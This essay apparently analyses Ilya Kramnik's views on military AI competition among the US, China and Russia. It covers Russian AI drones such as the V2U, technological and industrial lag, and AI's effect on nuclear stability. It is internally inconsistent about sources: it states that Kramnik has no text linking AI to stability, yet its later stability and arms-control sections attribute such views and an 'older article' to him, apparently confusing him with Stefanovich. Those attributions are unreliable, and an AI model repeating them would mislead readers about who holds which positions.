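# Ilya Kramnik on military AI competition among the United States, China and Russia

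## Who Ilya Kramnik is and what he has published on military AI

Ilya Kramnik is a Russian military commentator and a research fellow at IMEMO, the Primakov Institute of World Economy and International Relations, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences. He writes about weapons and the arms industry. The business magazine Profil publishes his articles and describes him on his author page, *Илья Крамник*, as a military observer and researcher. The Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a Moscow foreign-policy think tank, has also listed him among its experts.

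Military AI is software that does tasks for armed forces such as recognising targets, fusing sensor data or proposing plans. The United States, China and Russia are all working on it. A brief search turned up no article, interview or quoted comment in which Kramnik discusses military AI or autonomous weapons. Such a text may well exist, since he talks to broadcasters and a brief search can miss those remarks. A comparison of the three countries by him would be useful because he follows Russian arms production from the inside.

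### The record

Two recent items give an idea of his work, one a signed article and the other a set of comments to a journalist.

The article, whose translated title is "Prospects for the Development of the Defence Industry of Siberia and the Far East", appeared in Profil on 6 November 2026. It argues that the two regions have a special place in Russian arms production and that developing industry east of the Urals should be a Russian priority for decades to come. This is only loosely relevant to military AI, in that drones and missiles require factories.

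On 20 July 2026, Kramnik spoke to the state news service Vesti about Ukrainian missiles. Kunitsyna (2026), in *Эксперт Крамник* ("Expert Kramnik"), reported his view that Ukraine could create ballistic missiles only with European support. He added that it could not produce them on a large scale, because any such plant would be destroyed once found. He rated Ukraine as strong in strike missiles and weak in air defence. He was sceptical of plans for a jointly developed interceptor because he knew of no country that had built missile defence alone, quickly and easily. He said the work had always been expensive, hard and slow.

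These are short remarks to a news service, and some deserve more trust than others. The point about interceptors generalises from past programmes, so readers can check it against their history. The prediction that Russian strikes would destroy any discovered factory was made on Russian state media during the war, and Kunitsyna's report gives no evidence for it.

One item is about industry and the other about missiles, and neither has AI as its subject. They show that Kramnik judges a weapons programme by whether a country can make the weapon in quantity, how long that takes and what it costs. He may judge military AI the same way, but that is an inference from two texts, and the analogy with missile defence is weak. An interceptor needs new hardware at every stage, whereas guidance software costs almost nothing to copy once written, so a rule that weapons are always expensive and slow to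 produce may not hold for software. The Molfar Intelligence Institute, in *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's Autonomous Long-Range Weapons"), argues that AI guidance appeals to Russian weapon makers because it is cheap, it does not depend on critical components, and engineers can move it from one type of drone or missile to another.

Kramnik does not say in either item whether Russia lags behind the United States and China in military AI, or what Moscow should do about it.

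Other people's research supplies context but cannot fill that gap, because findings about Russian officials or officers are not evidence of what Kramnik thinks. Nadibaidze (2022) examined Russian views of military AI in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, a study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank. It came out in January 2022, a month before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and is now best read as a record of Russian thinking before the mass use of drones in that war. Zysk (2023) covered defence AI in Russia in *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*, published during the war for the Defense AI Observatory at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg.

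### The terms of the debate

Arguments about who is ahead in military AI often depend on terms that writers use differently. The first two to distinguish are automation and autonomy.

Automation is a machine carrying out a fixed sequence that people set in advance. A cruise missile on a preset route to a preset target is automated, however clever its navigation. Molfar Intelligence Institute researchers point out that by the 1980s, missiles like the American Tomahawk could work out where they were by matching camera images of the ground against stored pictures. These missiles were still automated, although image matching looks a lot like what people now call AI, because they used it only to correct their position. People had chosen the target and the route before launch.

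Autonomy is a machine choosing its own actions within a task. A drone that flies to an area, searches it, chooses a vehicle and attacks without a link to an operator is autonomous in that task. According to the same Molfar study, Ukrainian intelligence reports that Russia now has drones and cruise missiles that can search for and select targets on their own. Ukraine is a party to the war, so its claims should be treated with some caution. But the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, also judges in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U.

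Many weapons fall somewhere between the Tomahawk and the V2U, including the Tyuvik, a light Russian attack drone. Its developers say that an operator picks the target and the drone then completes the strike by itself, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). Russian drone experts say that its autopilot uses preloaded map data and image recognition, which lets it keep flying when jamming cuts both satellite navigation and the link to the pilot. A headline that calls both the Tyuvik and the V2U "AI drones" hides the most important difference between them, which is whether a person chooses the target.

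Russian usage also blurs the line between AI and automation. Russian military writers have a separate word for automation, *avtomatizatsiya*, but the country's Military Encyclopedic Dictionary treats AI as a foundation for automated control systems. It also lists uses ranging from searching and analysing information to drafting decisions and issuing commands automatically. This definition is broad enough to cover both a staff officer's database tool and a drone that searches for tanks, so readers learn very little from a claim that Russia is "using AI" unless they know which system is meant.

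Fielding means putting a system into regular use by troops, not just showing a prototype. The Tyuvik's developers presented and tested it in June 2024 but did not announce serial production until mid-May 2025. The Institute for the Study of War assessed that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale by early June 2025. This is compatible with the CSIS judgement on the V2U, because an army can use a weapon regularly in a few units long before it has enough of them to change how it fights. Comparisons of the three powers are misleading when they compare one country's prototype with another's fielded weapon.

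In an arms race, rival states build up weapons in response to one another. If each is modernising for its own reasons, such as cheaper chips or a shortage of soldiers, there is no race, even if all three countries buy similar drones in the same decade. This makes an arms race hard to establish from the outside. The difference matters for policy because restraint by one side can slow a race but does little to a rival who was never reacting to it. The phrase had critics early on. Gady (2020), in *Elsa B. Kania on Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition*, interviewed Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military at the Center for a New American Security, about what the magazine The Diplomat called the "fallacy" of an AI arms race.

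The war in Ukraine does contain a clear case of action and reaction. When one side jams drones, the other builds drones that can fly without a signal. But this contest is between Russia and Ukraine, so not every jam-proof Russian drone should be counted as a move against Washington or Beijing.

"Lag" also covers two problems that can occur separately. A country can be behind technologically, in what it can design (such as chips, models and sensors), or industrially, in what it can produce in quantity, at acceptable cost and from secure supplies. T-invariant's *"Sovereign" Means Military* (2025) describes a technological lag, with Russia losing ground in large language models and in exascale supercomputers, which perform at least a billion billion operations a second. The same article describes Russian forces already using AI to steer attack drones by camera. Both can be true because a program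 that recognises a truck from the air needs far less computing power than a large language model. A lag in civilian AI is therefore a poor measure of what Russia can put on a drone, though it may matter much more for software that analyses intelligence or drafts plans.

Kramnik's comments on Ukraine illustrate the same distinction, although he does not use these terms. He acknowledges that Ukraine is competent at designing weapons and missiles. He doubts it can produce ballistic missiles in large numbers, mainly because he thinks no large plant would survive long enough to do so. His doubts about interceptors start with the technology, where he thinks Ukraine is weak.

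In nuclear policy, strategic stability means only that no nuclear power has an incentive to strike first. It holds when each side expects that enough of the other's weapons would survive an attack to make retaliation certain and ruinous. The nuclear balance can be stable in this sense even while two states fight a proxy war or one invades a neighbour.

Not everyone uses the term so strictly, and Krause and colleagues (2025) treat the lack of an agreed definition as a problem. They propose a framework of three mechanisms for assessing whether a new technology pushes states towards stability or away from it, and apply it to Russian and Chinese work on hypersonic weapons, AI and quantum technology. They offer it as a guide to the direction of the pressure and do not claim that it settles the outcome. Under the narrow definition, most of the weapons described above have little effect on stability.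 A drone that finds trucks by itself may change a battle in Donetsk, but it gives nobody a reason to launch a nuclear first strike. Software that could reliably find an opponent's mobile missile launchers or submarines could give a state such a reason, because those are the weapons its opponent counts on to survive a first strike.

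## How Kramnik compares the three countries and whether Russia lags

Kramnik's comments come closest to an international comparison when he discusses drones in general, and there he covers Ukraine, Europe and China. On 20 July 2026, he told Vesti that Ukraine's drones were a case of "borrowed technologies" (Telyashev, 2026, translated title "Drones for Ukraine Are Assembled from Chinese Components"). He said the overwhelming majority of them consist of Chinese components, materials and assemblies, and that the European Union has decided to let Ukraine buy such parts with European money. He saw no successes or new designs from Europe's arms industry in this, although he thought the West at least had the political will to set up assembly plants and pay for them.

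In those remarks, Kramnik used the origin of components as his measure. He did not rank the United States, China and Russia, call their competition a race, or say where Russia gets its own drone parts. The origin of components is a reasonable measure of how exposed a country is, since a foreign supplier can stop selling, but it is a worse measure of design skill. A team can buy every motor, camera and circuit board abroad and still design a new weapon, so the step from "Chinese parts" to "no new designs" needs more support than Kramnik gave it.

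Kramnik's yardstick also counts against Russia. If Chinese parts make Ukraine's drones borrowed technology, then foreign parts make Russia's drones borrowed technology too. Kramnik might answer, for example, that Russia could replace its foreign parts and Ukraine could not, but he did not raise the subject. Applying his yardstick to Russia therefore tests the yardstick but does not show what he thinks about Russia's drones.

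### The United States and China

Other Russian writers have compared the American and Chinese programmes directly. In *A comparative analysis of the United States and China's experience*, Danilov, Danilova and Dubrovsky (2026) of RUDN University in Moscow count AI among the technologies that are changing the basic character of war. They argue that as China becomes more powerful, its international position gets more complicated, and its army needs to be able to protect Chinese interests in a conflict with developed states.

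On this account, China's army is preparing to fight developed states, so its build-up is at least partly a reaction to those rivals. For this to be an arms race, the United States would also have to be reacting to China.

The Russian article compares the United States with China and leaves Russia out, perhaps only because the journal ran it under the heading "China in the World".

Leadership in AI also does not guarantee leadership in drones. In *Every War Is Now a Drone War*, a podcast for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Bateman and Feldstein (2026) discussed whether the United States had fallen behind in a type of weapon that it had pioneered. A country with excellent AI models could still fall behind, because its army also needs cheap airframes and crews who have practised using them.

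In an April 2026 study for CSIS, Bondar places Russia outside the race to build the most capable AI models. Russian developers instead adapt open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. This leaves Russia far behind the United States and China in frontier models, but an army can still get a lot of use out of a model that someone else trained.

### What Russia can design

Kramnik's comments leave open whether Russia lags technologically, but there is fairly strong evidence that it does. T-invariant describes Russia's weakness in language models and supercomputers, and Russian AI drones contain foreign electronics. Some of these parts will have easy substitutes and others none, and an American brand on a chip does not mean that an American company sold it to Russia. The foreign parts are therefore better evidence of Russia's dependence than of what an embargo could stop.

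Serhiy "Flash" Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Zelensky on defence technology, studies data from Russian drones that Ukraine has shot down. Skubei (2026), writing for the Russian state outlet RT, quoted his description of some of the borrowed technology. Beskrestnov's example was a Jetson Nano, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia, running the fifth version of YOLO, a freely available program that finds and labels objects in images. He called this version rather old but good at recognising objects, and thought the Russians had been training it for several years.

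The computer and the original program come from abroad, and the Russians do the training. The Molfar Intelligence Institute traces some other Russian work to Dmitry Gavrilov, a researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. In 2022 he was talking about drone cameras, real-time image processing and navigation without GPS, and he was later named on patents for recognising military vehicles automatically. Molfar also reports that in 2023 a co-founder of the drone maker Albatros told the defence ministry about talks with Stanislav Ashmanov's team on a guidance system for FPV drones, which a pilot flies using live video from the drone's camera. "Borrowed" is accurate for the hardware in Russian AI drones but leaves out this engineering.

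Kramnik gives no causes for a Russian lag in AI. Buksha (2025), in *Russia at the Forefront of Front-Line AI*, cites a study the Russian government commissioned in 2021. It found a shortage of key staff, a weak venture capital market, few sales abroad and dependence on imported products. These problems predate the full-scale invasion, so wartime sanctions cannot be the whole explanation. Buksha argues that isolation from the global market has since redirected the Russian AI sector towards the battlefield and cyberattacks.

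How much does the technological lag matter at the front? Probably very little for a drone that only has to pick out a locomotive, but harder targets may be another matter. Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer at a Russian drone developer, the Centre for Integrated Unmanned Solutions, said in November 2026 that AI could not yet replace an experienced FPV pilot in the search for camouflaged targets. Life.ru (2026) reported his comments in an article whose translated title begins "A Tank in the Bushes Is a Dead End for a Robot". A neural network can recognise a military vehicle, he said, but a person can work out where one is hiding from indirect signs. (Tracks that stop at a treeline would be an obvious example.)

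Kuzyakin was describing a limit of AI, which counts as a Russian lag only if American or Chinese drones can already do better. But better models and faster onboard computers could help with this kind of task, so Russia's weakness in both may become a greater disadvantage as armies get better at hiding from drones.

### What Russia can produce

Kramnik wants more industry east of the Urals, but this does not mean he thinks Russia is behind. His doubts about Ukrainian missile production do not apply to Russian drones.

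Russia's defence ministry says drone supplies to the army are more than double the 2025 level, according to a July 2026 headline on Sputnik's *military drones* page. Sputnik is state media, and the ministry has a strong incentive to report success. The figure is also weak evidence about AI because it covers drones in general, most of which could be ordinary piloted ones.

Industrial strength depends on secure supplies as well as volume, so Russia's reliance on foreign components is a problem. A factory can double its output while becoming more dependent on imported boards. Still, CSIS found that unmanned systems and AI are priorities at every level of Russian policymaking, usually under civilian or dual-use labels that make it hard for outsiders to tell how much of the effort is military.

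### What Russia has in the field

In September 2026, however, Beskrestnov said that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in running neural networks on board drones. *Russia serially uses AI drones, Ukraine lags in scaling*, a Ukrainian news report on his interview with the technology site DOU, says he based this on Russia's use of mass-produced AI strike drones, the V2U and new versions of the Molniya. Ukraine had comparable prototypes, he said, but had not managed to mass-produce them.

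This is a large change from June 2025, when the Institute for the Study of War judged in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that neither side was using AI drones at scale. However, serial use can involve small numbers of drones.

Beskrestnov's statement deserves some weight because it is unwelcome to his own side and he has examined the drones. He also has a reason to stress the danger if he wants Ukraine to spend more on catching up, and RT had an obvious reason to publicise him. Most of the data he recovers is encrypted. The rest includes names of objects, such as "tank", "car", "railway" and "locomotive", which show what the developers trained the network to recognise. It doesn't include a hit rate or a count of how often a drone attacked the wrong thing.

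Russian officials describe similar uses. In June 2026 Defence Minister Andrei Belousov said that Russian drones used AI for navigation and image recognition and that the military was actively introducing it into air defence (Moscow 24, 2026). RT's other evidence is weaker. It cites a version of the Geran long-range attack drone called "Seeker", which appeared in defence ministry data that month. RT's experts thought the name might indicate machine vision.

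Russia does not lead in every kind of drone. RBC-Ukraine's *Putin publicly acknowledges Ukraine's edge in surprise statement* (2025) reports that Vladimir Putin admitted on television that Russia has fewer heavy drones known as Baba Yaga than Ukraine. This is also a lag in fielding, but it has little to do with AI.

### The V2U

The V2U shows how these judgements fit together. Beskrestnov said that an operator does not need to give a drone of this kind a specific target, but can instruct it to look for a railway, follow the line until it finds a train, and hit the locomotive. It needs no satellite signal because it navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored data. A railway is an easy case because the track leads to the target and trains are hard to camouflage, so this example does not contradict Kuzyakin's doubts about camouflaged tanks.

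Beskrestnov also noticed that the V2U's storage drive had grown from 128 gigabytes to two, three and sometimes four terabytes, and concluded that Russia's neural networks were getting bigger. This is doubtful, because even the largest standard version of the YOLO program he named takes up less than a gigabyte. Pictures of terrain for navigation, or recorded video, would fill terabytes much faster. If the drives hold terrain pictures, the V2U may be able to navigate over more territory without recognising targets any better.

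By Kramnik's standard, the V2U is borrowed technology because it depends on foreign parts. It is fair to say that Russia lags in the sense that it cannot yet supply such a drone with competitive electronics of its own. Production also relies on sellers Russia does not control, which is an industrial weakness. Replacing an American board with a Chinese one would protect the V2U from American export controls but make Russia more dependent on China.

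Despite this, Russia uses the V2U regularly, and the origin of its circuit board makes no difference to a Ukrainian unit under attack. Russia does not lag behind Ukraine in fielding AI strike drones. Beskrestnov did not compare the V2U with American or Chinese drones, so his statement does not show whether Russia is ahead of either country.

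## What the competition means for strategic stability and Russian defence policy

It is unclear whether Kramnik thinks military AI weakens strategic stability, because searches found no text in which he relates AI or long-range conventional weapons to the nuclear balance.

The nearest thing is an article on arms control in general, which Kramnik wrote for RIAC's website to present the Russian edition of the SIPRI Yearbook, an annual survey of armaments and disarmament by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. IMEMO's *On the SIPRI Yearbook*, an undated notice, includes a passage that appears to come from his article. The passage likens constant warnings of growing danger to the platitude that Atlantic cyclones cause St Petersburg's climate. It adds that someone must still record events and that the work of SIPRI and IMEMO gives people a scientific basis for judging them. Kramnik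 was promoting a book that his own institute helps to produce, and the passage does not address which weapons states should limit.

### The case that AI weakens stability

Better sensors and software could let one state find another's nuclear forces, and faster weapons could let it hit them before they move or fire. The threatened state might then give itself less time to decide whether to retaliate, or automate part of the response. A false alarm would become more dangerous because people would have less time to catch it. Istomin (2020) of MGIMO, Moscow's diplomatic university, noted in an article on technology and the risk of war that such fears were already growing among experts.

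Dmitry Stefanovich, Kramnik's colleague at IMEMO, makes a version of each of these claims but does not join them into a single argument. In *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* (2025), he expects AI to speed up the analysis of data from satellites and early-warning radars. He expects hypersonic missiles, which are very fast and can manoeuvre, to reduce the time an attacker needs to destroy a target. He considers the greatest threat to be a strike on the systems that command nuclear forces, which could stop the order to fire from getting through even if the attacker had not found every launcher.

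Missile defence could add to the danger. In *The Digital War Is the New Reality*, Baluyevsky and Pukhov (2026) predict that growing computing power will allow automated global systems for reconnaissance, strike and defence. Yuri Baluyevsky was chief of the Russian General Staff from 2004 to 2008, and Ruslan Pukhov directs the Center for Analysis of Strategies and Technologies in Moscow. They warn that much better missile defences may undermine nuclear deterrence. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles a country had left after a first strike against it.

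Kramnik's scepticism about new interceptors is a reason to doubt that this will happen soon, but he was talking about the war in Ukraine, so applying it to the nuclear balance is an inference.

A more general objection is that AI also helps the side that is hiding. In an article for RIAC whose latest references date from 2018, Stefanovich wrote that AI could help commanders move nuclear forces out of the way of an attack, guide "smart" decoys and make a missile's path harder to predict. He thought such improvements would strengthen stability as the Russian foreign ministry understands it, which depends on the ability to strike the enemy and assure retaliation. In 2025 he argued that no disruptive technology is strictly stabilising or destabilising, because much depends on how states use it and almost any move prompts a countermove.

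The attacker also has to destroy nearly everything at about the same time, because only a few of the defender's missiles need to survive. The objection is therefore fairly strong for submarines and mobile launchers, but weaker for command systems, which are harder to hide. Stefanovich says command systems are well protected, including against cyberattack, but were originally designed when there was no infrastructure in space.

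### Less time to decide

Russia's Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", is meant to get a launch order through even if an attack has killed the leadership. Stefanovich called a fully autonomous launch through Perimeter a theoretical possibility and said that a human always remains in the chain, but he judged full automation of a retaliatory strike technically feasible. He thought the idea of giving machines this authority in advance might return if strategic stability deteriorated rapidly.

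One objection is that a government that fears a first strike has better options than automation. It can buy more mobile launchers, decoys and backup communications, which give its leaders more time. Automation gives them less control and makes the country depend on its sensors never being wrong.

Automation's effect on stability also depends on when the system is meant to fire. A system that launches on a radar warning could start a war by mistake. One that fires only after nuclear explosions on home soil is less likely to do so, and may even make leaders calmer, since they no longer have to launch early to be sure of retaliation. Automation is therefore not always destabilising, though a fault in either kind of system could be catastrophic.

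The United States has promoted "meaningful human control" over AI, especially in nuclear command, and China has supported this to some extent. Stefanovich calls the American effort rather cynical because the United States is itself interested in using AI in the nuclear sphere. He cites Lattice, software from the American defence company Anduril that will autonomously exchange and process military satellite data, including early-warning data.

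This charge is only partly fair. A government can use AI to process satellite data and still leave the launch decision to a person. But the distinction matters little if that person has no other source of information, which was among the worries Stefanovich himself raised in the older article.

### Mistaken escalation

Stefanovich feared that officers would come to rely entirely on a machine's analysis to understand a military situation. People would still assess the situation, make the decisions and use the weapons, but they would have no independent way to check the software's output. An attacker could then mislead them by corrupting the data, without interfering with the weapons.

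He also worried about encounters between autonomous weapons from different countries. One of his examples was Poseidon, a Russian underwater drone that can carry a megaton-class nuclear warhead. He wrote that AI would be very useful on such a craft, but very dangerous if the craft got out of control or clashed with an opponent's drones.

The public evidence of AI in Russia's nuclear forces was modest when Kramnik was writing. For instance, researchers had built a neural network to predict how long missile system components would last, but ran its full-scale trial on air-conditioning equipment.

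People also make mistakes, though, and better software might prevent some of them. Stefanovich himself thought AI could help officers work out how large an attack was, where it came from and what the attacker intended. If officers can tell that a single missile is a stray, they have less reason to assume that a massive attack has begun.

In 2025 Stefanovich added that wider use of AI would gradually teach people its limitations. This is plausible for logistics, where a bad forecast soon shows up as a missing part. It is much less convincing for nuclear warning, because engineers have no data from a real nuclear missile attack and must test the software on simulations and false alarms. A system that does well on both might still fail in a real crisis.

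### Arms control

Stefanovich believes an arms race in new technologies has already begun. His best example is missile defence. The United States developed missile defences without limits, Russia responded with new vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons, and the United States then used these to justify developing its own nuclear arsenal. This fits the definition of an arms race, although each government had an interest in blaming the other for weapons it may have wanted anyway. He gives no comparable sequence for AI.

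Kramnik also says that Russia's hypersonic weapons have had more of a stabilising effect so far. There is a reasonable case for this when a missile is meant to get through defences after Russia has been attacked. But a fast non-nuclear missile can also threaten a command post, which he himself considers the most dangerous target. He thinks the United States may eventually have far more hypersonic weapons than Russia, and that parity may be one condition for new arms control agreements.

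Baklitskiy (2020), in *High-precision long-range conventional systems and their impact on strategic stability*, describes the classical way to achieve stability as seeking agreements that helped weapons survive, removed incentives for a nuclear first strike and kept offence and defence in a suitable relationship. Russia now wants to widen such agreements to cover every weapon that can perform strategic missions, whether nuclear or conventional, offensive or defensive. *Chapter 5. Assessing Development of New Types of Conventional Weapons* (2024), from the Moscow think tank PIR Center, links this to the growing ability of conventional weapons to perform those missions.

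An agreement of this kind would be hard to apply to AI. Inspectors cannot count copies of a program the way they count missiles and launchers, and the same image-recognition software could be used to find crops or missile launchers. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the Russian Federation said it attached great importance to military AI and wanted further discussion of it in international forums, though such discussion is still far from an agreement to limit it.

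Stefanovich proposes smaller steps. Governments could unilaterally declare what they consider acceptable and what would lead to rapid escalation. Experts could agree on a glossary so that officials at least mean the same thing by "artificial intelligence". He also wants some openness about how an operator's decision reaches a weapon and how early-warning systems use decision-support software.

In the older article, Kramnik called for additions to international conventions and for bilateral agreements to prevent incidents. He later proposed steps that are easier to take, perhaps because he was writing after what he calls the collapse of the arms control system. States could also abandon these steps more easily, since nobody can verify a declaration about software by reading it.

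### Where to build

Kramnik makes one clear recommendation for Russian defence policy, which is to develop industry east of the Urals. It comes from his Profil article, whose summary gives no reasons for it and does not mention unmanned systems.

Kramnik's comments on Ukraine's missile plants suggest one possible reason: factories far from the enemy are harder to destroy. That he applies this reasoning to Russia is an inference. Distance is likely to protect factories less over time because, as Baluyevsky and Pukhov note, the range of drones keeps growing.

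A factory in the Far East would also be closer to Chinese suppliers. This might make deliveries easier, but it would not reduce reliance on foreign parts, which Kramnik criticises in Ukraine's drones. The finished weapons would also be thousands of kilometres from the current front.

At least one eastern region still produces very few drones. Companies in Khabarovsk Territory, on the Chinese border, supplied just over 4,000 drones for the war in four years, according to *Предприятия Хабаровского края за 4 года отправили в зону СВО* (2026), a report on the regional news site EastRussia. Baluyevsky and Pukhov say that Russia and Ukraine each buy hundreds of thousands of FPV drones a month, which makes Khabarovsk's four-year total equal to about one day of either country's purchases.

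The comparison is rough because some of Khabarovsk's drones may be larger and more expensive than an FPV drone. But the funding is also small. For 2026 the authorities approved 245 million roubles (about $3 million) to buy equipment there, and the region plans to buy more than 1,400 locally made drones. These figures could support Kramnik's case, since a region that produces so little has plenty of room to grow, but they could equally mean that Russia would get more drones sooner by expanding factories elsewhere.

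### What to buy

The sources consulted contain no advice from Kramnik on which weapons Russia should buy, or on whether it should match its rivals or respond asymmetrically. Baluyevsky and Pukhov, by contrast, want Russia to reorganise its army quickly around drones, which by Russian figures caused more than 70 per cent of military casualties as of early 2025.

Their main argument is that drones and satellites now make it very hard to gather forces in secret, and that long-range precision weapons can hit whatever the drones and satellites find. A tank is built to fire at targets it can see, so it has lost much of its purpose. They doubt that adding protection and longer-range weapons to it is worth the cost, and they have similar doubts about unguided artillery.

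They propose replacing tank formations with assault infantry and drone units, and giving every soldier and vehicle counter-drone equipment. They want the troops to ride in well-protected infantry fighting vehicles of 30 to 40 tonnes, cheap enough to mass-produce and to lose, and consider the American Bradley ideal. Heavily armoured engineering vehicles would clear mines, and a single network would connect everyone to aircraft and long-range fire. These proposals call for some caution, because most of the evidence for them comes from a war in which neither side controls the air, and a war against a stronger air force could look quite different.

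AI plays a minor part in this plan. They credit the drone revolution to small, cheap hardware and to networks, above all the satellite internet service Starlink, and they expect AI to remain secondary for a long time. The early record supports this view. The Institute for the Study of War found that both armies had trouble with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to fibre-optic drones, which trail a cable so that jamming cannot cut the link to the pilot. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

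Their forecast looks less likely to hold for long-range attacks. CSIS reports that Russia has kept developing the V2U despite the civilian casualties it has caused. According to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Beskrestnov expects Russia's Shahed long-range drones to start identifying targets with neural networks too. He also predicts that jamming will eventually make satellite navigation impossible across all of Russia, so Ukraine's long-range drones, which fly too far to be guided by cable, will need another way to find their targets. AI could therefore become essential for strikes hundreds of kilometres behind the front even if it stays secondary near it.

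Baluyevsky and Pukhov believe that computing power will determine the strength of countries more than territory or resources. They expect Russia to fall behind the leaders in the medium term because it lacks competence, production capacity and a large enough market. This is in tension with their view of AI, which needs a great deal of computing, but they also want computing for satellites, sensors and communications. They say Russia has the resources to catch up if it acts quickly, though they do not explain how it would overcome its small market.

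Kramnik's advice on where Russia should build is compatible with most of their advice on what it should build. But a new industrial region takes decades to develop, whereas they want drones and computing power soon. Money spent on roads and housing in Siberia also cannot be spent on data centres.

Their plan for computing amounts to trying to match Russia's rivals. Russia could instead respond asymmetrically, accepting the gap in computing and making its nuclear missiles harder to find and intercept, much as it answered American missile defence with new delivery vehicles. This might preserve deterrence at a lower cost, but it would not give Russian infantry better communications or more drones.
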